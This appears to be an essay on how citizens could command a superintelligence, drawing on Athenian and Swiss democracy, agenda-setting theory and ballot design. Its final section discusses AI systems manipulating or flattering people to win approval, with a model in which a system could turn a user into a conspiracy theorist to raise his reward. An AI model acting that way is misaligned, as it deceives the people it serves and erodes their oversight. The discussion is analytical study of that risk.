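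**People whom the order would create.** An order to change the climate would alter where people live and whom they meet, and so which children are born. An order could also tell the superintelligence to build a billion new minds. Those minds may be grateful if the order passes, but if it fails, nobody will exist who was denied a vote. Counting their approval beforehand would make it possible to win a vote by proposing to create supporters, since designers could make the new minds like whatever created them.

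A strict "person-affecting" view avoids this by holding that people have duties only to those who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this view would also remove any moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. It is safer to deny possible people a vote while still giving weight to the lives they would have.

**Animals.** In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe that most animals cannot argue for their own interests and suggest that people should help them. Human trustees could vote on animals' behalf, but they could not ask a forest's animals whether cooler weather is worth less rain. A rule against driving species to extinction, for example, would require less guessing about what animals want.

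### Minds that can copy themselves

A digital mind is one that runs on a computer. People disagree about whether any existing AI system has interests that matter morally. Also, giving a vote to a system that only obeys its owner would give the owner another vote. But Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. On that view, an exact digital copy of a human voter would have a strong claim to vote.

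One person, one vote works partly because people can't produce voters quickly. A baby takes many years to reach voting age and may grow up to disagree with its parents. A digital mind could copy itself quickly and exactly, and each copy would start with the original's opinions. If one digital mind doubled in number every day, its copies would outnumber a country's 40 million adults after 26 days (2^26 is about 67 million) and the world's 6 billion adults after 33 days.

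Reversing a close vote would take far fewer copies. The citizens in the example approved the order by 18.72 million votes to 17.28 million, so its opponents could reverse the result with 1,440,001 copies. Both sides could keep adding copies until they ran out of computers, so the richer side would usually win. Requiring proof that each voter is one real person would not prevent this if each copy were a real person.

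Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies will have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds that can copy themselves. Their earlier paper suggests, as one possible change, making people share their voting power with any copies they create. Each lineage, meaning an original and all its copies, would have one vote in total. If a mind made a million copies, each would have about a millionth of a vote, so copying would gain it no voting power.

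The objection to splitting one vote among a million copies of a mind is that copies change. After thirty years of separate work and friendships, two copies may disagree about everything, and both have to obey the law. Giving each a millionth of a vote would then be hard to square with political equality. If a deleted copy's share went back to the others, they would gain power whenever one of them died. The rule also needs a definition of a copy, because someone could evade it by training a million new minds with the same opinions.

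A country could keep equal votes and limit copying with quotas or permits. Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept similar limits on human births if anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. But these rules would restrict a freedom most people now take for granted. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about democracy among copied minds, adds that anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want them. So the limit would be hard to maintain, and people who evaded it could create a large population of copies without votes.

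Even if nobody cheats, digital minds could eventually form an enormous majority and control taxes and property by voting. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating most of them with a lasting wish to protect human rights and privileges. That might keep humans safe under equal voting, but the designers would have chosen the majority's opinions before it voted.

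## Athens and Switzerland as records of direct popular rule

The longest records of citizens deciding policy for themselves come from ancient Athens and modern Switzerland. Athenians did so for most of the two centuries before 322 BCE, in an open-air assembly where any citizen could speak before the vote. Swiss citizens have voted on federal questions since 1848 and now mostly vote by post.

Athens and Switzerland both excluded many adults from voting. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* puts fourth-century Athens at about 30,000 full citizens among 250,000 to 300,000 residents, because women, slaves and foreigners had no vote. Swiss women did not get the federal vote until 1971.

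### How Athens divided the work

In Athens, a council of 500, with fifty men drawn by lot from each of ten tribes, prepared the assembly's agenda. The assembly debated the council's proposals and normally voted by show of hands. The popular courts, whose jurors were drawn by lot from a panel of 6,000, tried cases and could cancel measures the assembly had passed.

In the later fourth century the Athenian assembly met forty times a year, which the historian Mogens Herman Hansen thinks was a legal maximum. His *How Often Did the Athenian Ekklesia Meet?* (1987) replies to Edward Harris, who holds that Athenians could add meetings in an emergency and who returned to the question in *How Often Did the Athenian Assembly Meet?* (2010). They disagree less than it seems, since Hansen accepts that Athenians would have broken the limit if they had to. *How Often Did the Athenian Dicasteria Meet?* estimates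 that the courts sat more often, on 150 to 200 days a year.

Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, argued that about 6,000 citizens came to a normal assembly, not the 2,000 or 3,000 that historians had previously thought. No fourth-century source gives a figure, but certain decisions, including grants of citizenship to foreigners, were valid only if at least 6,000 citizens voted on them by ballot. The assembly passed each grant at one meeting and had to ratify it at the next, whatever kind of meeting that was. Historians know of some sixty people who received such grants between 368 and 322 BCE, and there were probably many more. Athenians must therefore have expected 6,000 voters at ordinary meetings.

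Excavation supports the same conclusion. The first meeting place, on a hill called the Pnyx, covered about 2,400 square metres. At 0.4 square metres a person, a figure Hansen got from modern architects, it would have held 6,000 people. Athenians later enlarged it twice. Attendance is inferred here from laws and floor space. If the inference is right, at most a seventh of the roughly 43,000 citizens attended any one meeting in the fifth century, and between a quarter and a third of about 21,000 citizens attended in the fourth.

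Athens had to work to get even that many people to come. In the fifth century officials drove people out of the marketplace with a rope dipped in red dye, and anyone it marked could face a fine. In the fourth century Athens paid people to attend instead. By Aristotle's time a citizen earned one and a half drachmas at each of the ten principal meetings and one drachma at each of the other thirty. Paying 6,000 people at every meeting comes to 270,000 drachmas a year, or 45 talents. Hansen rounds this up to 50 and counts it among the largest items in the budget.

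Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, argues that Athenians accepted such cumbersome arrangements because taking part made people better citizens. A few professional administrators could have decided much faster. The argument is hard to test, and the worst decisions on record came from people with plenty of practice at taking part.

### Mytilene, Sicily and the generals

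In 427 BCE the city of Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, surrendered after a revolt against Athens. According to the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian assembly voted "in the fury of the moment" to kill every adult man there and enslave the women and children. It sent a trireme, an oared warship, with the order to Paches, its commander there. By the next day many Athenians regretted the decision. The assembly met again and narrowly passed a motion for mercy by show of hands.

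A second trireme left about a day and a night after the first. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), describes its crew eating at the oars and sleeping in turns, while the first crew did not hurry because it found the errand horrid. Paches had just read the death sentence when the second ship arrived. Athens still executed more than a thousand men it held responsible for the revolt.

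Cosmos Institute lists the Athenian assembly's vote to kill the men of Mytilene among its more brutal episodes but omits the reversal, which matters more for popular command. Voters corrected themselves within a day, which is fast for any government. The reversal arrived in time to save the men because the voyage was long and the crew carrying the first order rowed slowly.

Twelve years later the assembly voted to send sixty ships to Sicily. Envoys had told it, wrongly, that a Sicilian ally had enough money to pay for the war. Thucydides claims that most Athenians did not know how big the island was or how many people lived there. He may be exaggerating, since he also mentions an earlier Athenian expedition to Sicily, and some of its veterans were presumably in the assembly.

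Five days later the assembly met again to decide on equipment. Nicias, whom it had made a general against his will, tried to talk it out of the plan. When that failed, he described the enormous force the war would need, hoping the cost would put people off, but the assembly approved the force. Thucydides writes that the few who disliked the idea kept quiet because they were afraid of looking unpatriotic if they raised their hands against it.

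In 414, when the Athenians could still have turned back, Nicias wrote home to ask the assembly either to recall the army or to send another as large. The assembly sent another, and a year later the Syracusans and their allies had destroyed both. The Athenians had voted on Sicily a second time and later a third, but neither vote helped because they had the facts wrong and waiting did not correct them. At Mytilene, they had known what they were ordering and only had to calm down.

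In 406 BC an Athenian fleet won a battle near the Arginusae islands, but a storm kept it from rescuing the crews of its wrecked ships. Six of the eight generals in command came home, and the assembly took up their case. Xenophon says in *Hellenica* that they were close to persuading the crowd of their innocence when it grew too dark to count hands, so the assembly postponed the decision to another meeting.

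A family festival fell between the two meetings. Xenophon reports that the generals' enemies used it to recruit men to come to the next meeting in mourning clothes and pose as relatives of the drowned. He also says they bribed a councillor, Callixeinus, who proposed judging all the generals in a single vote, with no further defence and with death as the penalty.

Some citizens served Callixeinus with a summons for making an unlawful proposal. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. Another speaker moved that those who had issued the summons be judged by the same vote as the generals, and they withdrew it. Members of the presiding committee refused to put an illegal question to the vote, but when the crowd threatened them too, all of them gave way except the philosopher Socrates.

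The assembly first voted to try each man separately. After an objection, it voted again, chose a single verdict for all eight, and condemned them. Athens executed the six it had in custody. The Athenians soon regretted the decision and ordered the prosecution of those who had misled them.

Xenophon did not admire the democracy, which may have influenced his account of the bribe and the false mourners. The sequence of votes is more informative. A night's delay and a second vote saved the Mytileneans, but in 406 the delay gave the generals' enemies time to organise, and the second vote condemned the generals to death.

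### How Athens repaired its system

The summons that the crowd shouted down was already Athens' main legal defence against bad decrees. Any citizen could prosecute the proposer of a decree that broke the law. The case went to a popular court, where several hundred jurors heard both sides and cast secret ballots. If a majority voted for the prosecution, the court cancelled the decree and punished its proposer. The voters who had passed it faced no penalty, because in theory they had been deceived.

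Historians disagree about what kind of check the court was. On the older view, the court was the people sitting in another form, so cancelling a decree was much like the second vote on Mytilene. Hansen (2010) rejects this view in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*. He thinks the court was a separate institution and, by the fourth century, the supreme one, though he concedes that many specialists reject his conclusions. Either way, the people who reviewed a decree had sworn an oath, listened to a full case and did not have to raise their hands in front of a crowd.

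The larger reform came after the Athenians restored democracy in 403. They had lost it twice, the first time by the assembly's own vote in 411. The reform separated laws, which were general and permanent, from decrees, which dealt with particular cases or temporary needs (Hansen 2016, *The Authenticity of the Law about Nomothesia inserted in Demosthenes Against Timokrates*). The assembly still passed decrees, but only bodies of lawmakers called *nomothetai* could pass laws. A decree could not override a law, and a citizen could prosecute someone for proposing a law against the city's interest.

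Historians disagree about who the lawmakers were. Hansen (1985), in *Athenian Nomothesia*, argues that they came from the same panel of 6,000 as the jurors. Canevaro and Esu (2023), in *Once Again on Aristotle and the Identity of the Athenian Nomothetai*, identify them with a special session of the assembly. If Canevaro and Esu are right, the assembled people still made the laws, but through a slower procedure. Canevaro, in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, finds that Athenians came to argue about new laws "as though there were a constitution", although they had no separate constitutional document.

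Two further changes are directly relevant to the trial of the generals in 406. A law aimed at a named person needed the assembly's permission, given by secret ballot with at least 6,000 voting. Around 355 the assembly also lost the power to try political cases, so a charge against a general went to a court. Attendance seems to have risen during the decades when the assembly's powers shrank. Hansen attributes the rise to attendance pay, but the figures at least don't show that limits on the assembly drove people away.

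### What Swiss voters can do

In Switzerland a parliament passes the laws and a seven-member Federal Council governs. Voters step in through three instruments.

| Instrument | What starts it | What voters decide | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | Parliament changes the constitution or wants to join certain international bodies | Whether the change goes ahead | People and cantons |
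| Optional referendum | 50,000 signatures within 100 days of a law's publication, or a request from eight cantons | Whether the law takes effect | People |
| Popular initiative | 100,000 signatures within 18 months | Whether to adopt a constitutional amendment that citizens have proposed | People and cantons |

Switzerland is a federation of 26 states called cantons. Six of them count as half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes. A proposal needs 12 of these and a majority of the popular vote, so it can win the popular vote and still fail. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of voters backed an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. This double majority rule gives a voter in a small rural canton far more weight than a voter in Zurich.

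The mandatory referendum is at L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' proposed scale of democratic control, because the vote starts automatically and its result is binding. The initiative lets citizens call a vote on a question that parliament would rather avoid.

Between 2021 and 2025 the Swiss voted on 44 federal questions, or about nine a year, ranging from three in 2023 to thirteen in 2021. They also vote on cantonal and local matters, often on the same day. Federal turnout in those five years varied from about 38 percent in February 2025 to about 66 percent in November 2021, when a Covid law was on the ballot. In most federal votes, around half of the electorate decides the outcome.

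Swiss voters reject most initiatives proposed by other citizens. From 1891, when initiatives were introduced, to the end of 2025, they accepted 26, about one in nine of those that reached a vote. The rejected ones still had some influence, since parliament often answers an initiative with a milder proposal of its own. Opponents gather enough signatures to force a vote on fewer than one new law in ten, and voters uphold most of those laws. The Swiss public acts more as a check on parliament than as a source of new laws, though parliament takes that check into account when it writes a law.

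### Women's suffrage and minarets

In February 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should have the federal vote. Two thirds voted no, and the proposal passed in only three cantons. When men voted again in February 1971, two thirds approved it.

This can be read as a success, because an electorate that could have kept excluding women eventually admitted them by an ordinary vote. But the change came 123 years after the founding of the federal state and decades later than in most of Europe. A procedure that makes change difficult protects whatever exists, including injustice. The men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused women the cantonal vote as late as 1990, and the Federal Supreme Court had to end the exclusion that year.

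In November 2009 the Swiss approved an initiative to ban the building of minarets, of which the country had four. The government and parliament had recommended rejecting it, and polls had suggested it would fail, but it won 57.5 percent of the vote and a majority in 22 of the 26 cantons. The signature campaign had started in 2007, so voters had about two and a half years to think about the ban. Neither that time nor the requirement to win both the popular vote and a majority of cantons protected a small religious minority against a majority spread across nearly the whole country.

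The ban also took very little work to carry out. Its text went straight into the constitution, and officials only had to stop permitting new minarets. The four existing minarets stayed up because the proposal put to voters did not call for demolishing them.

### Delay as a safeguard

The Athenians and the Swiss could survive some bad decisions because orders took time to carry out, they could punish the people in charge, and they could often withdraw the orders. A superintelligence would affect these protections very differently.

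A superintelligence would carry out a vote with almost no delay. It might complete an order to act against a city within the hour, which would leave voters little time to change their minds and stop it, as Athens did by sending a second trireme to Mytilene. There would also be no reluctant crew to slow the order down, as there was on the first trireme. Voters would lose a reason to hesitate before the vote as well, because they would be sending a machine instead of going themselves. Many of the Athenians who chose war in 415 BC would have to row to it, though they voted for it anyway, so this restraint was never strong.

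Swiss delay is partly political. In February 2014, 50.3 percent of voters approved an initiative requiring yearly immigration quotas within three years. Quotas would have broken an agreement with the European Union, so in December 2016 parliament passed a law that left them out and gave local jobseekers some priority instead. Supporters of the initiative called this a betrayal, with some justification, because the constitution now required quotas. An obedient superintelligence would have introduced the quotas on time and let the agreement collapse. Whether that would have been a loss depends on whether the 50.3 percent wanted quotas even if the agreement ended, and the ballot did not include that question.

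Voters would keep some of their power to punish. Athenians could try a general who failed them, and Swiss voters can replace their members of parliament every four years. Trying a machine for following orders would make little sense, but someone would still have drafted the order and vouched for the facts behind it. Athens' practice of prosecuting the proposer fits that situation well. It might even work better than it did in Athens, because nobody could blame a failure on poor execution. The risk, which Athenian generals also faced, is that angry voters may blame someone else for their own mistake.

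How far an order can be recalled depends on how much of it has yet to be carried out. In 2016 Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative on the taxation of married couples, after the government had told them that about 80,000 two-earner couples paid more than they would if unmarried. The true number was about 454,000. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, its first annulment of a federal vote. This was easy even after three years, because rejecting the proposal had changed nothing. If the same false figure had persuaded voters to give an order to a superintelligence, the superintelligence would have carried it out before the court ruled.

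Voters could restore the lost time with a standing order that requires the system to wait 100 days before carrying out any new instruction, the same period Swiss citizens have to collect signatures for a referendum on a new law. Children would die during those 100 days if the instruction were to fight malaria, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies.

The Swiss parliament can make an exception to the normal referendum procedure by declaring a law urgent, which puts it into force at once and leaves any referendum for later. In the 1930s it used urgent decrees so freely that much legislation escaped a popular vote, and the government ruled under emergency powers through the Second World War. Voters restored the normal procedure in 1949, by 50.7 percent, through an initiative that the government and parliament opposed. In Athens, the delay before the first order of 427 could be carried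 out came from the voyage to Lesbos, which the Athenians could not shorten by declaring the order urgent. Legal limits were easier to remove, and in 406 the crowd set the law aside in one afternoon. A waiting period written into a superintelligence's instructions would likewise last only as long as the people who could waive it chose to keep it.

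## How many decisions the public can take, and who writes the questions

A citizen who gives one hour a week to commanding a superintelligence, and needs two hours to understand each question, can answer 26 questions a year. That is almost three times the number of federal questions Swiss voters have recently faced. The superintelligence may act millions of times a day, and even at one million, the citizen would vote on about one act in 14 million.

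Citizens could answer far more questions by dividing the work. Suppose a country has 100 million adults and sends each question to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If each adult answers 26 questions a year and spends two hours on each, the country can answer 2.6 million questions a year. Each question would still get 2,000 hours of human attention, roughly what one person works in a year. But 2.6 million questions a year is only about 7,100 a day, or 0.7 percent of a million daily acts.

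Dividing the work also means that each citizen would help to decide only one question in 100,000 and would have to live with other people's answers to the rest. Unlike the losers of a referendum, who had the same say as everyone else, they would have had no say in those answers. Separate panels can also contradict each other. One may approve a reservoir in a valley while another approves 5,000 homes there, and somebody would have to decide which order stands. A briber would need to buy only 501 votes, and on a close question the random selection of panel members could reverse the result.

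### Tired and absent voters

These figures assume that everybody takes part and gives the last question as much thought as the first. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) tested the second assumption with a natural experiment. Some voters had more local contests on their ballots than others, so they reached the same question after making more decisions. These voters were more likely to skip the question or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would have been 8 percent lower and 6 percent of the propositions they studied would have passed instead of failing.

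Other evidence suggests the effect is modest on ballots of ordinary length. Los Angeles County (2024) reported on a trial that moved local contests to the top of the ballot and the presidential contest to the bottom. A contest lost about a fifth of a percent of its votes for each place further down the ballot. Participation rose by 11.6 percent in contests for mayor and fell by only 2.5 percent in the presidential contest, apparently because voters went looking for it. Texas has drawn the order of its propositions by lot since 1986, and those near the top have done no better than those near the bottom. KCET's *With 17 Props on the Ballot, Will Voters Just Say No* found that in 93 California elections, voters rejected 44 percent of propositions on ballots with more than 13 and 42 percent on shorter ballots.

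Answering 26 questions over a year would probably not exhaust people. Many would still skip them, since around half of Swiss voters skip a typical federal vote. If half of the 100 million adults did the same, the panels could handle only 1.3 million questions a year, and people with spare time or strong opinions would probably answer most of them. The country could pay people to take part, as Athens did. At $20 an hour, paying every adult for a year of participation would cost $104 billion.

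### Goals, limits and single acts

Because the public can answer so few questions, each answer has to cover many acts. Suppose the country wants its superintelligence to build homes. Voters could give three kinds of order:

| Kind of order | Example | Votes needed | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single act | Build 400 flats on the old railway yard | One for each site | Materials and schedule |
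| Limit | Never build on a flood plain | One for all sites | What counts as a flood plain |
| Goal | Give everyone a decent home by 2040 | One for the whole programme | What "decent" means, whose land to use, and which other work to give up |

Voting on single acts gives the public the most control over each act, but it would have time to vote on only a handful of building sites. A limit applies to every site but doesn't set a goal. Setting a goal takes the least of the public's time, but it leaves the most for the superintelligence to decide.

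Each yes-or-no choice that voters leave open doubles the number of programmes the system can choose from. Suppose a housing programme involves 30 of these choices, such as whether to allow tower blocks or build on farmland. There are then 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible programmes. Voters could settle all 30 choices and leave only one programme, but this would take almost 14 months at 26 questions a year. If they settled 20, the system would choose among 1,024 programmes. If they settled only three, which may be all that "a decent home for everyone" does, it would choose among about 134 million.

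An obedient system would try to fill these gaps with what voters meant, but some may have meant a private bathroom, others just a dry roof, and most may never have thought about tower blocks. Schneier's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* compares a ballot to a restaurant menu, which reduces what people want to a few standard options and loses most of the detail. When millions of people have approved one sentence for different reasons, there is no single intention for the system to discover, so it has to choose how to fill the gaps, even if it has no aims of its own.

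The system could send the important gaps back to the public, perhaps to panels of 1,000 people. But someone would have to decide which gaps are important. If the system decided, it would set the agenda, and the public would never see the questions it judged too minor to send.

### A choice between one proposal and the status quo

An agenda-setter who makes the only proposal can get a result that most voters dislike, even if every voter is well informed and the count is honest. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, the setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if voters reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget.

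Suppose voters are deciding how many homes the superintelligence should build each year, from 0 to 100,000. It now builds 10,000. The median voter wants 50,000, with half of the other voters wanting fewer and half wanting more. The housing official who writes the question wants 100,000. Each voter prefers whichever number is closer to his or her ideal.

If the official proposes 89, the median voter compares a plan that is 39 away from 50 with a status quo that is 40 away, and votes yes. Everyone who wants more than 50 does the same, so the proposal passes. At 91 the median voter would vote no, along with everyone who wants fewer homes. The limit is

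2 × median − fallback = 2 × 50 − 10 = 90

The official can therefore pass almost 90, although a majority would choose 50 over 90 if anyone offered it. The worse the fallback, the more the official can get:

| Homes built if voters say no | What the official can pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 100,000 |
| 10,000 | Almost 90,000 |
| 30,000 | Almost 70,000 |
| 45,000 | Almost 55,000 |
| 50,000 | No increase |

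Romer and Rosenthal had American school budgets in mind, where the setter may be a superintendent who sincerely believes that more spending is good for the community. Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's budget, spending could fall back to a very low level, often zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept spending at or above the previous year's amount. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to use the fallback as a threat.

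Voters might want every standing order to expire after a year so that the system never acts on old instructions, but this would give more power to the official who writes the proposals. If all housebuilding stopped unless voters renewed the order, the official could pass almost any proposal, because the alternative would be no new homes. Keeping last year's order in force until voters replace it removes that threat, but it also protects past mistakes. Once the system builds 90,000 homes a year, an official who likes that number can keep it by not proposing a cut.

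In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) admits that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes a single vote with full turnout and a setter who knows exactly what voters want. Human officials have to guess what voters want and may leave a margin for error. An official with an obedient superintelligence could ask it for the most extreme proposal that would pass, so the model may fit popular command better than it fits Oregon's votes.

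### The order of the votes

A setter who must offer several options can still control the result through their order. Suppose three voters rank three housing plans:

- Ana prefers flats, then a new town, then repairs to old houses.
- Ben prefers a new town, then repairs, then flats.
- Cleo prefers repairs, then flats, then a new town.

Flats beat a new town by two votes to one, a new town beats repairs by two to one, and repairs beat flats by two to one. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle. If the setter puts two plans to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

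| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats or new town | Flats | Flats or repairs | Repairs |
| New town or repairs | New town | New town or flats | Flats |
| Repairs or flats | Repairs | Repairs or new town | New town |

The plan that the setter holds back until the end always wins. Voters who look ahead can change the result but can't escape the setter's influence. In the first row, Ana can see that flats will lose to repairs, her last choice. If she votes for the new town in the first round, it wins both rounds. A setter who expects this can pick a different order.

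Cycles cannot occur if the options lie along one line, such as a number of homes, and each voter likes options less the further they are from his or her ideal. They become hard to avoid when options differ in more than one way. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a setter can then design a series of majority votes that leads from any starting point to any other, including to a plan that every voter likes less than some alternative. The result needs these conditions:

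- The options vary along at least two dimensions, such as the number of homes and the tax that pays for them.
- Each voter prefers the option closer to his or her ideal.
- No option beats or ties with all the others. With an odd number of voters, such an option normally exists only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters pair off exactly on opposite sides of it, which almost never happens.
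- The setter knows everyone's preferences, and voters choose the option they like better in each vote without looking ahead.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) modelled voters who look ahead and a setter who cannot commit to future proposals. In many settings with a rich range of policies, the model's setter still gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, provided she can fit each new proposal to the results so far.

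There are practical limits on how far a series of votes can move a result, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014). If the options are points on a map, a median line is any line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Each vote can move the result further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the map is 100 units wide and the yolk has a radius of 1, moving the result 40 units from the centre takes at least 20 votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the map. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that moving a result towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

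Voters with time for 26 questions a year would surely notice if 20 of them were about housing and each reversed the last. Panels would remove this protection, because a setter could put the 20 questions to 20 different panels in one afternoon, and hardly anyone would see more than one of them. A superintelligence could also plan the sequence of questions, which would be far too complicated for most officials to do. A country that uses panels should therefore publish their questions in sequence and limit how often anyone can reopen a subject.

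### Misleading questions in California

The people who write ballot questions can also hide what a proposal does. In 1994, tobacco companies led by Philip Morris put Proposition 188 on the California ballot and presented it as a strict statewide smoking law, but it would have replaced local bans with weaker state rules. Health groups campaigned against it, and about 70 percent of voters rejected it.

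In 2024, voters narrowly approved the "Protect Patients Now Act", which required certain health-care providers to spend nearly all their revenue from a drug-discount programme on patients. Its conditions appeared to fit only the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which was sponsoring a rent-control measure on the same ballot. The state's main landlords' association paid for most of the campaign for the act.

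Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, caricatures the tactic as an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and gives $10 billion to a special interest. He thinks that most such measures fail, but only after a lot of effort, and that enough pass to keep the tactic popular.

The economist John Matsusaka (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that voters can rely on endorsements from groups they trust. To learn whether a "Forest Preservation Initiative" favors the timber industry, they can follow the Sierra Club, an environmental group whose lawyers have read it. Corporations supplied $2.0 billion of the $4.2 billion spent on California ballot campaigns from 2000 to 2020, but Matsusaka cites a study of more than a century of state initiatives about business that found many more against business than for it. If endorsements reduced the time for each question from two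 hours to ten minutes, a citizen could answer 312 questions a year.

This depends on somebody making endorsements and on voters noticing them. *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom* (Burnett and McCubbins, 2013) reported that voters made only limited use of endorsements on three ballot measures. The news site Voice of San Diego described an inconclusive study, which suggested that a measure's wording matters less when voters receive more information from the campaign. Few of the 2.6 million questions that panels could answer each year would have a campaign, and a group that makes endorsements, such as the Sierra Club, could not read them all. Wording would therefore matter a great deal, and most panel members would probably ask the superintelligence what the question meant.

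### Ways to share the agenda

**Citizen initiatives** end the official's monopoly on proposals. If the system builds 90,000 homes a year and officials refuse to propose a cut, a group with enough signatures could propose 50,000 and win. But it could also win with 11,000, which is slightly closer to the median voter's ideal than 90,000 is. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that their model also fits California's initiatives, because putting a rival proposal on the ballot is expensive. A superintelligence would make drafting almost free, which should produce more rival proposals, but also far more than voters have time to consider. Sponsors would still rely on the superintelligence for facts and forecasts, as officials do.

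**Agenda bodies chosen by lot** would give the choice of questions to people whose careers don't depend on the answers. The Athenian council of 500 did this work, although Xenophon's account of the bribed councillor shows that a lottery does not guarantee honest members. No such body could search a million acts a day for the ones that deserve a vote. It would have to ask the superintelligence for a shortlist, without knowing what the list left out. It could check by drawing a few hundred acts at random from the system's records and looking for any that belonged on the list.

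**Rival drafters** would compete to write the winning proposal. If a drafter who wants 100,000 homes offers 89,000, an opponent who wants none can beat it with 12,000. The first can then offer 87,000, and they will keep moving until both are close to 50,000. When cycles are possible they may never settle, but Nicholas Miller reports that electoral competition tends to keep results within four yolk radii of the centre. Rivals also have a reason to attack each other's forecasts. If both forecasts come from the same superintelligence, the rivals can still expose a dishonest assumption, but they may miss a mistake that both forecasts share. To catch it, they would need a separate source, such as an independently built system or a statistics office with its own surveys.

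**A duty to present several options** could put 50,000 on the ballot next to 90,000. But an official could also comply by offering 88,000, 89,000 and 90,000, so opponents should write at least one option. If the options form a cycle, with each losing to another in a head-to-head vote, no order of voting is neutral. Drawing the order by lot would at least stop the setter from choosing the winner. Voters would still depend on the superintelligence to tell them what each option would cost and do.

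That dependence can undo all four remedies, because whoever supplies the forecasts can influence the result without writing a single question. Suppose private builders would put up 30,000 homes a year if voters rejected the official's plan, but the forecast says 10,000. If voters knew the true figure, the official could pass a plan for almost 70,000. The false forecast raises that limit to almost 90,000, an increase equal to the error. The error need not be dishonest, because every forecast rests on assumptions that somebody has to choose. Voters could order the forecaster to publish its past forecasts next to what actually happened, but they could check its forecasts of what would follow a rejection only when they had voted no.

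## When the superintelligence shapes the preferences it is told to follow

A superintelligence that advises the public could mislead voters with a false forecast of what a plan will do. It could also change what voters want, and they would then give different orders even if they had every fact right.

Suppose 60 percent of citizens are happy with their homes, and voters order the superintelligence to raise the figure to 90 percent. It could build better homes, or it could talk to people every evening until they stopped minding small, dark flats, which would be quicker and cheaper. Either way, a survey would show 90 percent, and citizens would sincerely report that the system had done what they asked.

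An obedient system would build the homes, because that is what the voters meant. But obedience protects only the order they have already given. By next year's vote, they will have taken a year of advice from the system, and it will be obeying preferences it helped to form. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if a system is judged only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respected people or succeeded in changing what they want.

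### Manipulation, side effects and advice

Some influence is deliberate. An official with access to the superintelligence could tell it to make a housing plan popular, or a majority could order it to convert the minority to the majority's view.

A system rewarded for approval can also learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Developers train many current models on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that this can reward a model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If a superintelligence's makers taught it what "obey" means by rewarding whatever people approved of, it might learn to seek approval instead of obeying.

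Even a system with no stake in the answer influences the people it informs. A voter who asks how a gene drive works will probably leave with a different opinion of gene drives. Unless the system refuses to answer, it has to decide which facts come first and which to leave out.

Intent alone doesn't determine whether influence is acceptable, since teachers change people's minds on purpose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. Someone whose answers shift may have thought harder about the question, or may have stopped considering all the information.

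### A model of changing preferences

Researchers often describe an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that what people want never changes.

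Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person the system serves, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the system's possible actions
- T, the probability of each new state of the world and each new cognitive state, given the current ones and the action
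- R_θ, the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to each step

Because T covers cognitive states, an action can change the person judging the outcome as well as the world. A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

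In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob scores each step like this:

| | The system does nothing | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

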